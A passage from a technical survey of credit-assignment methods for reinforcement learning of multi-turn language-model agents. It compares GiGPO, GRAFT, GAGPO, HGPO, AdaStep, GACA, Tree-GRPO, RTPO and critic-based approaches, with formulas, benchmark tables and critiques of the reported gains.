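Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 turns, and WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products in which the agent must buy one that fits a description. They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with groups of eight rollouts and the same hyperparameters for every method. The success rates, in percent, are averages over three random seeds:

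| Benchmark and model | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | GiGPO, divided | GiGPO, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 54.4 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 80.4 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 51.5 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| WebShop, 7B | 68.7 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 75.2 |

The extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. Removing either the trajectory-level or the turn-level credit substantially lowered the success rate.

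Results vary more when other groups rerun the comparison. *GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that GiGPO scored higher than GRPO in three of the four settings, but on WebShop with the 1.5B model, GRPO reached 66.4% and GiGPO 62.5%. In *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used the newer Qwen3-1.7B, both methods reached 71.1% on ALFWorld, but on WebShop GRPO reached 38.8% and GiGPO 64.6%. GiGPO usually does better, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the setup.

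These benchmarks also suit the method because their states recur often. In the ALFWorld runs that Feng and colleagues tracked, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one turn. Early in training, over 20% contained ten or more. With eight rollouts, a group can be that large only if some rollouts revisit the state. The group's mean return is then not quite a proper baseline for an action, because it includes returns from later turns of the same rollout, which depend on that action. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight turns because the rollouts had come to follow similar routes.

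### Passing value backward through a graph

The credit GiGPO gives a turn still depends on luck and mistakes in every later turn. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, which removes much of this dependence by replacing the rollout's own outcome with the estimated value of the next state.

The trainer merges all the rollouts of a prompt into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each turn is an arrow from one node to the next. The final state of a rollout has a fixed value, its outcome reward. The trainer then works backward, setting the value $V$ of every other node to the discounted average of the values its arrows lead to. Because rollouts can loop, it repeats this until the values stop changing. The credit for a turn is the change in value:

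$$\hat A_{i,t} = \gamma V(z_{i,t+1}) - V(z_{i,t})$$

In the example, with $\gamma = 1$, the node values equal the true state values, so the credit at turn 1 is exactly +0.25 or −0.25 and its error falls to zero. Turn 2 leads straight to an outcome, so its credit still includes the luck and its error stays at 0.125.

The effect on the update is smaller than these errors suggest. GRPO's credits for the four good queries sum to +1, and so do GRAFT's, at 0.25 each. If the four messages were identical word for word, the totals would match in any sample where the rollouts that reached the next node were exactly those that wrote the good query. But real messages contain different reasoning even when they lead to the same search, and GRPO would raise the probability of one wording and lower that of another because of what happened later, while GRAFT gives both the same credit. GRAFT also benefits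 when different routes lead to the same state, because it estimates that state's value from every rollout that passed through it.

Yao, Fu and colleagues prove that GRAFT's credit never has a larger mean squared error than GiGPO's or GRPO's when the environment is deterministic, the only reward comes at the end, and the state values are exact. Under these assumptions, the value of the next state equals the action value, so GRAFT's credit equals the advantage and has zero error. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish how accurate the credit is when the values are estimated from eight rollouts. The environment in the search example is also not deterministic, which is why an error remains at turn 2.

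With the 1.5B model, GRAFT reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 82.3% on WebShop, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. The GiGPO results come from the earlier paper rather than a rerun of the method. On seven question-answering datasets, where the agent uses a search engine, the gain was much smaller, from an average of 47.2% to 48.6% with the 7B model.

Part of these gains may come from how GRAFT normalises the credits within each node, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In an ablation on ALFWorld, removing this step from a simpler version of GRAFT lowered the success rate from 96.1% to 71.3%, slightly below GRPO's 72.8%, even though the unnormalised credit is the one that follows the definition of the advantage. True advantages in long tasks are small, so normalising may help largely by making the updates larger. Larger updates can't explain all of the gains,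 though, since the unnormalised version still reached 72.9% on WebShop, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

The full version of GRAFT also adds the average credit of the turns reachable after the current one. This should change little, because under the graph's values the credits of all the turns leaving a node average to zero, except at states where some rollouts ended and others continued. The reported gain on ALFWorld, from 96.1% to 97.2%, is about as large as the spread between seeds.

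### Mixing the next state's value with the actual outcome

GAGPO uses a simpler estimate of the state value, the group mean $m(z)$ from GiGPO. It calculates the change in value at each turn and then passes credit backward along each rollout:

$$\delta_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma\, m(z_{i,t+1}) - m(z_{i,t}), \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = \delta_{i,t} + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{i,t+1}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at turn $t$, which is zero before the last turn. The value after the last turn is also zero. The formula is generalized advantage estimation with group means in place of a critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 0$, the credit is the one-turn change in value, as in GRAFT. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R_{i,t} - m(z_{i,t})$, which is GiGPO's turn-level credit. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.8$. In the search example with $\gamma = 1$, this gives an error of 0.12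 at turn 1.

GAGPO and GRAFT estimate a state's value from different sets of rollouts. Suppose one rollout reaches a rare state, moves to a common one and then fails, while five other rollouts succeed from the common state. GAGPO values the rare state at 0, since the only rollout that reached it failed. GRAFT values it at about five sixths, almost the same as the common state.

GAGPO doesn't add trajectory-level credit. With the 1.5B model it reached 93.5% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on WebShop, and adding that credit lowered these to 88.2% and 70.1%. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gave 85.8% and 64.9%. The formula with $\lambda = 1$ should agree with the one that uses actual returns, but Zhu, Yu and colleagues report 91.7% on ALFWorld for the first and 87.1% for the second. Either the versions differ in some other detail or separate runs can differ by several points.

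### Equal observations with different histories

All these methods treat states as equal if their descriptions match, but a description can leave out something important. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to cool a pot and put it on the stove. Wang and colleagues quote an observation from this task that lists an apple, an egg and a lettuce on a sink. The observation doesn't show whether the pot in the agent's hand has already been in the fridge, which affects the chance of success.

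How much harm this does depends on whether a method uses the actual outcome. Suppose the results pages after the good and the bad query looked the same. GiGPO would put all eight second turns in one group with a mean of 0.5, so its turn-level credits at turn 2 would be the same as GRPO's. These credits would be noisier than if the pages differed, but the expected update would still point in the right direction.

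GRAFT would give the merged node a value of 0.5, the same as the start. Both queries would then get zero credit, and the agent would never learn to write better ones, however many rollouts the trainer collected. With $\lambda = 0.8$, GAGPO would still give the good query an average credit of +0.2, four fifths of the correct amount. Using some of the actual outcome therefore reduces the error from wrong matches, which may be part of the reason that $\lambda = 0$ did poorly.

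He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how often the histories also match. Their agents see the current observation and only the last few turns. With a memory of four turns and the 1.5B model, the share of turns that had at least one match was:

| Earlier states that must also match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
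| None | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |

Almost every turn can be matched with another turn if only their current states must be the same, but few can if their whole memories must also be the same. Training only on turns with fully matching histories failed.

The HGPO method computes a separate credit for each row of the table and takes a weighted average of the credits. The weight is proportional to $k+1$, where $k$ is the number of earlier states that match, so the five credits have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. HGPO leaves out any group whose credit is zero.

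A formal result in the paper describes this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Its variance formula adds the groups' variances as if their errors were uncorrelated, but each smaller group is contained in the larger ones, and all of them include the turn's own return. Averaging therefore removes less noise than the formula implies.

HGPO's gains over GiGPO were modest. With the 1.5B model and a two-turn memory, HGPO raised the success rate from 90.2% to 92.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebShop. Extending GiGPO's memory from two turns to four raised the success rates more, to 93.3% and 73.2%. If observations leave out important facts, showing the agent more of its history may be worth trying before changing how credit is assigned.

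### How much to trust the turn-level credit

GiGPO gives the turn-level credit the same weight at every state, although it is much more reliable at some states than at others. AdaStep sets the weight separately for each anchor state, using the share of the variance in returns that is due to the choice of action:

$$w(z) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(z,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[R \mid z]}$$

If later events cause most of the variation, the weight is close to zero. At turn 2 of the search example, the variance between actions is 0.0625 and the total variance is 0.1875, so the weight is 1/3. Applying this weight reduces the mean squared error of the turn-level credit from 0.125 to 0.042. Part of that reduction comes from making the credits smaller, since giving every turn zero credit would also reduce the error, to 0.0625. More usefully, the weighting shifts emphasis towards states where the choice of action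 matters.

In the pot task, four rollouts washed the pot, which does nothing to cool it. GiGPO gave this action a credit of +4.13 in the one rollout that later succeeded, and AdaStep reduced it to +0.86. Across three models and three benchmarks, AdaStep's success rates were 0.5 to 9.4 points higher than GiGPO's.

The weight can be estimated only if a group contains at least two different actions, each with at least two returns. For other groups with varying returns, Wang and colleagues kept the full turn-level credit because this worked best in their tests. With the 7B model on ALFWorld, keeping it scored 97.6% and ignoring it scored 92.2%. GiGPO scored 92.7%, so the gain over GiGPO disappeared when the credit in those groups was ignored.

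*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which weights turn-level against trajectory-level credit at each turn by how surprising the agent's message was. Surprise is the average negative log-probability of the message's tokens, divided by the average for the whole rollout. A message of average surprise gets 75% turn-level and 25% trajectory-level credit, and one at least twice as surprising gets only turn-level credit.

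This makes the baseline depend on the action, so the expected update can change direction. Surprising messages get less credit than ordinary ones with the same outcome when the state is better than the start, because the turn-level baseline is higher there, and more credit when the state is worse. That might encourage useful exploration when things are going badly, but it means the baseline changes the training signal as well as reducing noise.

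With the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, GACA reached a success rate of 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise scores within each rollout gave 88.5%, which suggests that which turns get which weights matters. However, the paper reports the best checkpoint from one training run per model size. For the 1.5B model, that checkpoint came at update 275. At update 150, where the original GiGPO runs ended, the success rate was 92.2%.

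The published improvements over GiGPO are hard to compare because the GiGPO results themselves vary. These are the success rates for the 7B model, with GiGPO's result in the same paper first:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 90.8 → 98.4 | 72.8 → 82.8 |
| GAGPO | 88.8 → 95.6 | 73.3 → 77.5 |
| HGPO, four-turn memory | 95.6 → 96.0 | 77.8 → 79.3 |
| AdaStep | 92.7 → 97.7 | 77.6 → 82.4 |
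| GACA | 90.8 → 98.2 | 75.2 → 83.6 |

GiGPO's score on ALFWorld ranges from 88.8% to 95.6%, a spread nearly as large as the biggest gain in that column.

### States that occur only once

The methods also differ in how they treat a turn whose state has no match. GiGPO and AdaStep set its turn-level credit to zero, so it gets only trajectory-level credit. GACA instead compares the turn's discounted return with the average over all turns for the same prompt. This favours late turns in successful rollouts because they are closer to the reward.

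In GAGPO, the value of a state that only one rollout visits is that rollout's discounted return from that state. If a rollout leaves the states it shares with other rollouts and never returns to them, every turn after it leaves gets zero credit before normalisation. Credit for the outcome goes to the turn on which it left and, in decreasing amounts, to the turns before it. This is reasonable if that turn decided the result, but the agent learns little from the later turns.

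GRAFT also gives zero one-turn credit to a state with a single recorded action, because the state's value is the discounted value of the next state. If credits from later turns make the total nonzero, GRAFT divides that total by its own absolute value, which turns even a tiny credit into +1 or −1.

### Choosing the settings

Exact matching works well if the environment describes the same state in the same words every time. A timestamp or a randomly ordered list can prevent identical states from matching. GRAFT can instead merge states whose text embeddings are similar, and *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes GiGPO as grouping states with equivalent meaning. This risks merging states with very different values. For example, terminal outputs reporting zero failed tests and one failed test look almost alike. It is safer to remove the irrelevant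 fields and match the rest exactly, or to compare the underlying state, such as the files in the sandbox, if the trainer can read it.

Two turns should count as matching only if they also agree on any part of the history that affects success but isn't visible in the observation, such as what the agent is carrying. For an agent that keeps its full history in context, only rollouts with the same opening turns match completely. If there are too few of these, the trainer can create more by branching rollouts. Before training, it helps to count how many turns have a match and how many groups of matching turns contain more than one action.

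A discount helps separate repeated visits to a state, but it also penalises slow successes. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a success 20 turns away counts 0.36 times as much as an immediate one, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.82 times as much. In a WebShop task that Wang and colleagues describe, GiGPO gave the correct choice of flavour +3.33 in a purchase that took 8 turns and −1.51 in one that took 23. But removing the discount lowered GAGPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 93.5% to 82.7%. If the length of a solution doesn't matter, a $\gamma$ near 0.99 seems a sensible starting point.

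For GiGPO, an equal mix of turn-level and trajectory-level credit is a good default. In GACA's tests with fixed weights, turn-level shares of 25%, 50% and 75% gave success rates of 91% to 93%, while either kind of credit alone gave about 85%. Choosing the mix needs more caution for methods that rely on the value of the next state, because they may do better without trajectory-level credit but are also the most vulnerable to wrong matches.

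## Branching the rollout at a chosen turn

An agent that keeps its full history in context will rarely reach exactly the same state in two independent rollouts. A trainer can make two rollouts share a state by going back to a chosen turn of one rollout and letting the model continue from there again. Both rollouts then have the same history up to that turn, so any difference between their outcomes comes from what happened afterwards. Sampling also takes less compute, because the model doesn't repeat the opening turns.

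### Growing the trees

Ji and colleagues built their method, Tree-GRPO, on this idea. For each prompt, the trainer does the following:

1. Sample $M$ complete rollouts. Each one starts a tree.
2. In each tree, pick $N$ turns at random, leaving out final answers.
3. Continue from each picked turn to the end of the task, and add the result to the tree as a new branch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $L$ times.

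Each tree has $LN+1$ rollouts, so the group has $M(LN+1)$. Most of the experiments used $L=1$ because repeated rounds must run one after the other.

Let $B$ be the average cost of a complete rollout in tokens and tool calls. A randomly picked turn lies about halfway through, so a continuation costs about $B/2$, and the total is

$$MB + MLN\,\frac{B}{2}$$

The paper's formula omits the second $M$, but the procedure picks $N$ turns in every tree, and the budgets in the results match the version given here. With $M=2$, $N=2$ and $L=1$, the trainer gets six rollouts for about as much sampling as four would take without branching. However many branches the trainer adds, it always gets fewer than twice as many rollouts as it would from the same budget without branching. Branching saves compute only during sampling, since the training objective still includes every rollout in full, with a separate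 copy of the shared turns for each.

### Credit within a tree and between trees

Tree-GRPO computes two credits for each rollout and adds them. The within-tree credit is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward in its own tree, and the between-tree credit is the same reward minus the mean over the rollouts in all the trees. Ji and colleagues also divide each difference by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, but the following example leaves out this division.

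Suppose the trainer builds two trees for the search task. In the first, the agent writes the good query (G), then opens the right page (R) in one branch and the wrong page (W) in the other. In the second, it writes the bad query (B), and again opens the right page in one branch and the wrong page in the other. Only the rollout with the good query and the right page succeeds.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Within-tree credit | Between-tree credit | Sum |
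|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, R | 1 | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| G, W | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| B, R | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, W | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both rollouts of the first tree contain the same query message, so the update adds up their credits for it. The within-tree credits are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. From within-tree credit, the model learns to prefer the right page after a good query, but it learns nothing about the query itself. It learns about the query from the between-tree credits, which sum to $0.75 - 0.25 = +0.5$ for G and to −0.5 for B.

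Both rollouts in the second tree failed, so comparing them gives no signal. The right page was the better choice there too, and failed only because of bad luck with the search service. Between-tree credit lowers the probability of both pages equally.

The cancellation is one case of a wider pattern. If $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group share a turn, the group mean includes all $n$ of their rewards, and the expected update for that turn shrinks to $(G-n)/G$ of the true one. In ordinary GRPO $n$ is always 1, which gives the harmless factor $(G-1)/G$. In a tree the factor varies, because a new branch starts after the picked turn and all the tree's rollouts therefore share its first turn. With $M=2$, $N=2$ and $L=1$, the first turn gets none of its true update from within-tree credit and half from between-tree credit. A turn that belongs to only one rollout gets $2/3$ of its true update from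 within-tree credit and $5/6$ from between-tree credit, for a total of $3/2$. In this setting, Tree-GRPO without division trains late turns three times as strongly as opening turns. More trees reduce the imbalance, while a single tree would give the opening turn no net credit.

All of this assumes that every token counts equally. The Tree-GRPO objective instead averages over the tokens of each rollout, which breaks the exact cancellation when branches differ in length. If the successful branch in the example makes a rollout of 1,000 tokens and the failed one makes a rollout of 2,000, each token of the good query gets

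$$\frac{0.5}{1000} - \frac{0.5}{2000} = +0.00025$$

from within-tree credit, half as much as each token of the right page choice. If the failure were the shorter rollout, the same query would get a negative credit. Neither number has anything to do with how good the query was. Dividing by a constant instead of the rollout's length restores the cancellation.

### Shared openings in ordinary GRPO

The same arithmetic applies whenever rollouts happen to begin with the same text, even if nobody branched them on purpose. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, worked this out for GRPO with outcome rewards. Let $\lambda$ be a set of rollouts that share a prefix, $\bar R_\lambda$ their mean reward, and $\mu$ the mean reward of the whole group. Then

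$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} (R_i - \mu) = |\lambda|\,(\bar R_\lambda - \mu)$$

The update is therefore the same as if a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, had given the shared text the mean reward of the rollouts that contain it. The proof assumes that every token in the group has the same weight and that the trainer makes only one update per batch.

To see how often this happens, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on single-turn mathematics problems. With six answers per problem, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had an overlap that created a separate step. With 36 answers, all 1,100 groups did. An overlap of a few words counts, so these figures don't measure how much text the answers shared. That amount grew during training as the model's answers became more alike. When an agent independently generates two messages that make the same search, their reasoning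 usually differs somewhere, and the shared prefix ends at the first different token.

Sullivan and Koller suggest that this hidden structure casts doubt on the need for methods that add step-level credit, such as GiGPO. The theorem is correct, but it only regroups terms already in the update and doesn't remove any noise. The baseline is also still the group mean, whereas anchor states and within-tree credit compare a turn with others that start from the same state.

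They also see a flaw in the factor $|\lambda|$. Suppose that three of six answers share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The opening's mean score of 0.33 is below the group's mean of 0.42, so GRPO makes the opening less likely, even though the best answer starts with it. Because three answers share the opening, $|\lambda|$ triples the weight of this update. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it.

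For independent rollouts, this factor does not seem to be a mistake. The policy gradient weights each opening by how often the policy writes it, so an opening that appears in three of six answers counts for more than one that appears once. Lowering a common opening's probability is also right if its continuations do worse than average under the current policy. Dividing by $|\lambda|$ gives common and rare openings equal weight, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the success rate. The division may still help by encouraging exploration. In an artificial task where the best path ran close to heavily penalised ones, λ-GRPO found the best path more often in all six settings.

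On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5B model averaged 57.4% accuracy with λ-GRPO and 53.9% with plain GRPO when training included a penalty for drift from the reference policy. Without the penalty, the averages were 55.8% and 48.4%. The model scored 51.8% before training, so nearly half of the gain without the penalty comes from avoiding the drop that plain GRPO caused. For a 1B Llama model, λ-GRPO raised the average from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty and lowered it from 10.0% to 9.7% with it.

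### Tests on search questions

Ji and colleagues tested their method mainly on questions that an agent answers with a search engine. The multi-hop questions require the agent to combine facts from several documents, usually in three or four turns. The team trained on one dataset, HotpotQA, and averaged exact-match accuracy over four test sets. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3b, with the budget measured in complete rollouts per prompt.

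| Sampling and credit | Budget of 4 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rollouts, GRPO | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| Trees, within-tree credit only | collapsed | 34.6 |
| Trees, between-tree credit only | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Trees, both credits | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| Trees that branch at tokens, both credits | 22.2 | not reported |

Between-tree credit alone is GRPO on a group of branched rollouts. Its gain of two points presumably comes mostly from having six rollouts instead of four. Adding within-tree credit brought another three points, which is the best evidence in the paper that comparing branches helps. But more than half of those three points came from Bamboogle, a test set of only 125 questions, where the model got eight more right. The scores also have no error bars.

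The smaller trees contained three rollouts each and the larger ones seven. Ji and colleagues attribute the collapse to the unreliable baseline that three rollouts provide. Silent trees probably contributed too. At a success rate of 30%, three independent rollouts all have the same outcome 37% of the time, compared with 8% for seven, and a shared opening makes identical outcomes more likely. The lack of credit for the opening turn can't fully explain the collapse, because the larger trees don't credit that turn either and training with them didn't collapse.

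Token-level branching, which restarted from a random point inside one of the model's messages, did almost ten points worse than no branching. Ji and colleagues argue that such forks have no clear purpose and split what should be a single decision. A fork late in a message may also leave little to decide, because the reasoning before it already implies the query. Ji and colleagues wrote this version for the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about token-level methods designed for mathematics.

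The benefit varied with the size and family of the model:

| Model | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5b | 11.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama3.2-3b | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 41.8 | 45.3 |

Some of the large gains for small models seem to come from learning to search repeatedly at all. With a budget of two rollouts, the 3b model scored 14.9 under GRPO and 31.6 with a single tree of three. The gain was only 1.4 points at 7b. At 14b it was 3.5, but GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes probability ratios for whole rollouts, reached 44.2 without branching. On questions that need only one search, where a two-turn rollout leaves little to branch, GSPO slightly beat Tree-GRPO at 7b, 52.5 to 52.2.

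### Choosing where to branch

For a fixed budget, more trees give more variety in the opening turns, and more branches per tree give more comparisons later on. At a budget of about 16 rollouts, Ji and colleagues obtained these scores with Qwen2.5-3b:

| Trees ($M$) | Branches per tree ($N$, with $L=1$) | Rollouts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 33.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 24 | 36.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 24 | 36.5 |
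| 4 | 5 | 24 | 37.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 24 | 35.3 |

The four branched settings are within two points of each other, so the exact shape seems to matter less than having branches at all. Ji and colleagues recommend setting $N$ near the number of turns in a typical rollout. That makes sense for rollouts of three or four turns, but for sixty turns it would take a very large budget, so the trainer has to be more selective about where it branches.

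PATR, the method in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li et al., 2026), uses a scoring model to choose which rollouts to branch. It starts four rollouts of a coding task and scores the unfinished ones every 13 turns. It then splits the most promising rollouts into two continuations each and stops those that are going badly. The scores affect only which rollouts PATR splits or stops, and it assigns credit as ordinary GRPO does.

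Li, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 22.2% of them after GRPO, 24.8% after training with randomly chosen branches, and 27.2% with the best scorer. Random and scored branching differ by 12 issues, with one attempt at each issue, so the difference could easily be chance. Scoring every 15 turns instead of every 13 made a larger difference, lowering the result to 23.4%, and the 27.2% came from the best of six settings tried on the same benchmark. Random branching doesn't reliably help. On FrozenLake, it raised the success rate of a 3B model from 66.8% to 72.7% but lowered that of a 0.5B model from 66.5% to 56.3%.

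Selective branching also biases the group, as Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the trainer splits the promising rollouts, situations that look promising appear more often than they would under the policy, and the group mean no longer estimates the success rate. Giving each of the two continuations half the weight of the original rollout corrects for the splitting, even though the scorer chose which rollouts to split. It doesn't correct for the rollouts that PATR stops early, which stay in the group as negative examples although some might have recovered.

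### Crediting only the turn after the fork

After a fork, Tree-GRPO gives a branch's credit to all of its remaining turns, but the branches start from the same state only at the first of these turns. A trainer can instead use the continuations only to measure that first turn. VinePPO, a 2024 method for language-model reasoning, set a precedent by replacing PPO's critic with estimates from sampled continuations.

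*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The trainer first samples a complete rollout, the trunk, and saves a snapshot of the environment before every turn. It then works backward from the last turn. At each turn, it restores the snapshot, samples two new messages, and continues from each to the end of the task. Only the new message at the fork receives credit, equal to its continuation's outcome minus the mean of the two outcomes. The trainer updates the model before moving to the previous turn, so continuations from earlier turns use the updated model. It does not train the model on the trunk.

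With two continuations, the expected credit for every turn is half of the advantage, so RTPO avoids the uneven weights of Tree-GRPO. But a pair with matching outcomes is a silent group, and this happens at least half of the time at any success rate. Silent groups are more common when the trunk is bad. If the agent made a fatal mistake in its second turn, for example, every later fork will fail whatever the model writes.

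The amount of text sampled also rises steeply with the number of turns. For a trunk of $T$ turns, the trainer samples about as much text as in $T+2$ complete rollouts, which is 5 rollouts for a three-turn task and 62 for a sixty-turn task. In the sixty-turn task, only about 3% of the sampled turns contribute to the update. Li, Cao and colleagues limited their main experiments to three turns for mathematics and six for web search.

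Their criticism that shared turns in Tree-GRPO inherit signals from whole rollouts, which disturbs the gradient, seems overstated. Without length averaging, the within-tree signals on a fully shared turn cancel, and the between-tree signals average the outcomes of several continuations. That average estimates the turn's value better than a single outcome does. Credit for turns further down a branch is noisier than credit at the fork, but as in ordinary GRPO, it doesn't push them in the wrong direction on average.

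RTPO and Tree-GRPO had close results in experiments. In a test on mathematics problems that gave all methods the same full history, a 4B model averaged 79.1% with RTPO and 74.7% with Tree-GRPO. Most of that gap comes from four of the 30 problems in the AIME25 competition. In an airline booking test, where the agent changes a database as it works, a 1.7B model succeeded in 17.5% of attempts with RTPO, 16.3% with Tree-GRPO and 11.3% with GRPO. Each method had four attempts at each of 20 tasks, so RTPO succeeded in one more attempt than Tree-GRPO.

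### What the environment must support

Tree-GRPO resumes a rollout by giving the model only the earlier text. This is enough when the agent queries a search engine over a fixed collection of documents, because earlier searches don't affect the results. It isn't enough if the agent's actions change the environment. For example, if a coding agent edits a file in turn 10 and the trainer later forks the rollout at turn 5, the new branch would start with the edited file, even though its history doesn't include the edit.

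The trainer then needs to restore everything a later turn could depend on: files, database rows, running processes, login sessions, and the memory of any simulated user. Each branch also needs its own copy of this state so that parallel branches don't interfere. Randomness after the fork should be independent between branches, as the calculations above assume. Differences between branches are also harder to attribute to the turn at the fork if the trainer can't restore the state exactly.

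If the environment can't save snapshots but is deterministic, the trainer can start a fresh copy and repeat the recorded actions up to the fork. The model doesn't have to regenerate the opening turns, but their tool calls run again, so replay helps little when one of them is a ten-minute test suite. Live websites and real users can't be restored or replayed. A useful check before training on branches is to restore a few states twice, send the same action to both copies, and see whether the replies match.

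## Estimating credit when states neither repeat nor can be restored

When an agent works on a live website or with a real customer, the trainer has no matching states to compare and no snapshots to branch from. It has to use a model to estimate each turn's value by generalising from similar rollouts, so the accuracy of the credit estimates is limited by the model.

### Learned critics

The oldest approach trains a critic $\hat V$ to predict the outcome from the history. *Turn-PPO* builds its critic by adding an output layer to a pretrained language model. It takes the critic's prediction at the last token before each agent message and trains the critic to minimise the squared difference between that prediction and the discounted reward that followed.

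The change in prediction over one turn, plus any reward received, is the temporal-difference error. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) passes these errors backward along the rollout, with the same formula that GAGPO applies to group means. GAGPO needs states that recur, but a critic can predict a value for a state that occurs only once. If the outcome $R$ is the only reward and $\gamma = 1$, the formula expands to

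$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\,\hat V(h_{t+k}) - \hat V(h_t)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the credit is $R - \hat V(h_t)$. A bad critic adds noise but doesn't change the direction of the expected update, because its prediction is only a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the credit is the difference between two predictions, $\hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$. This removes the noise from later turns, but an error in $\hat V(h_{t+1})$ can depend on the action and bias the update in the wrong direction.

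In the search example with an exact critic, the mean squared error at turn 1 falls from 0.1875 at $\lambda = 1$ to about 0.15 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and to zero at $\lambda = 0$. A critic that always predicts 0.5 would give both queries zero credit at $\lambda = 0$.

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) argues that GAE fails on long tasks because the temporal-difference errors are close to zero until the end, so early turns get little of the outcome. This is true of a critic that has learned nothing, and every critic starts out inaccurate. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the outcome has a weight of only 12% in the credit for an action twenty turns before the end. If the critic is accurate, its prediction changes at the turn that decides the result, however early, and that turn receives the whole change as credit.

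ArCHer, an early method from 2024, put the critic at the level of whole messages and used a policy-gradient update for the tokens within them. Many later PPO implementations instead treated every token as a separate action. *Turn-PPO* returns to whole turns, partly because discounts behave badly over tokens. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 leaves 90% of the reward after ten turns but only 0.004% after a thousand tokens. The token-level version therefore had to fix both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1, while *Turn-PPO* worked best with 0.99 and 0.9. These are the average rewards:

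| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Most of the benefit of *Turn-PPO* is that training didn't collapse, which ordinary token-level PPO already achieved. The further gains on WebShop are 0.01 to 0.03, without error bars. The gains are larger on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, but its reward includes a time penalty and so isn't outcome-only. *Turn-PPO* also clips whole turns at once, which blocks updates on turns where the policy has shifted a lot. Some of its advantage may come from this clipping rather than from better credit assignment. Using a critic also doesn't always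 improve results. In the GiGPO experiments, PPO, which has a critic, trailed GRPO, which doesn't, by 18 points on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model.

A critic can be trained from outcomes alone, but it is a second large model to train. *Turn-PPO* needed a critic learning rate five to ten times higher than the policy's, and small changes to either rate could make training fail. With a critic, the trainer doesn't need groups of rollouts for the same question. PPO did best with a single rollout per question, which is an advantage if every rollout takes up a customer's time.

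A critic's typical mistake is to learn which tasks are hard without learning which turns matter. Its predictions can then look accurate while the differences between them are mostly noise. Held-out rollouts from the current policy, on tasks that the critic hasn't trained on, can expose this. For exact state values,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V(h_t))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(R - V(h_{t+1}))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t))^2\big]$$

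The prediction error should fall from one turn to the next by as much as the mean squared change in value. In the search example, it falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, and the drop of 0.0625 is $0.25^2$. If the mean squared change in a critic's predictions is much larger than the drop in its error, the changes are mostly noise, and $\lambda$ should stay near 1. A critic that passes this test is a good forecaster, but Zhang treats its credits as proxies until someone checks them against continuations or interventions.

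### Redistributing the outcome

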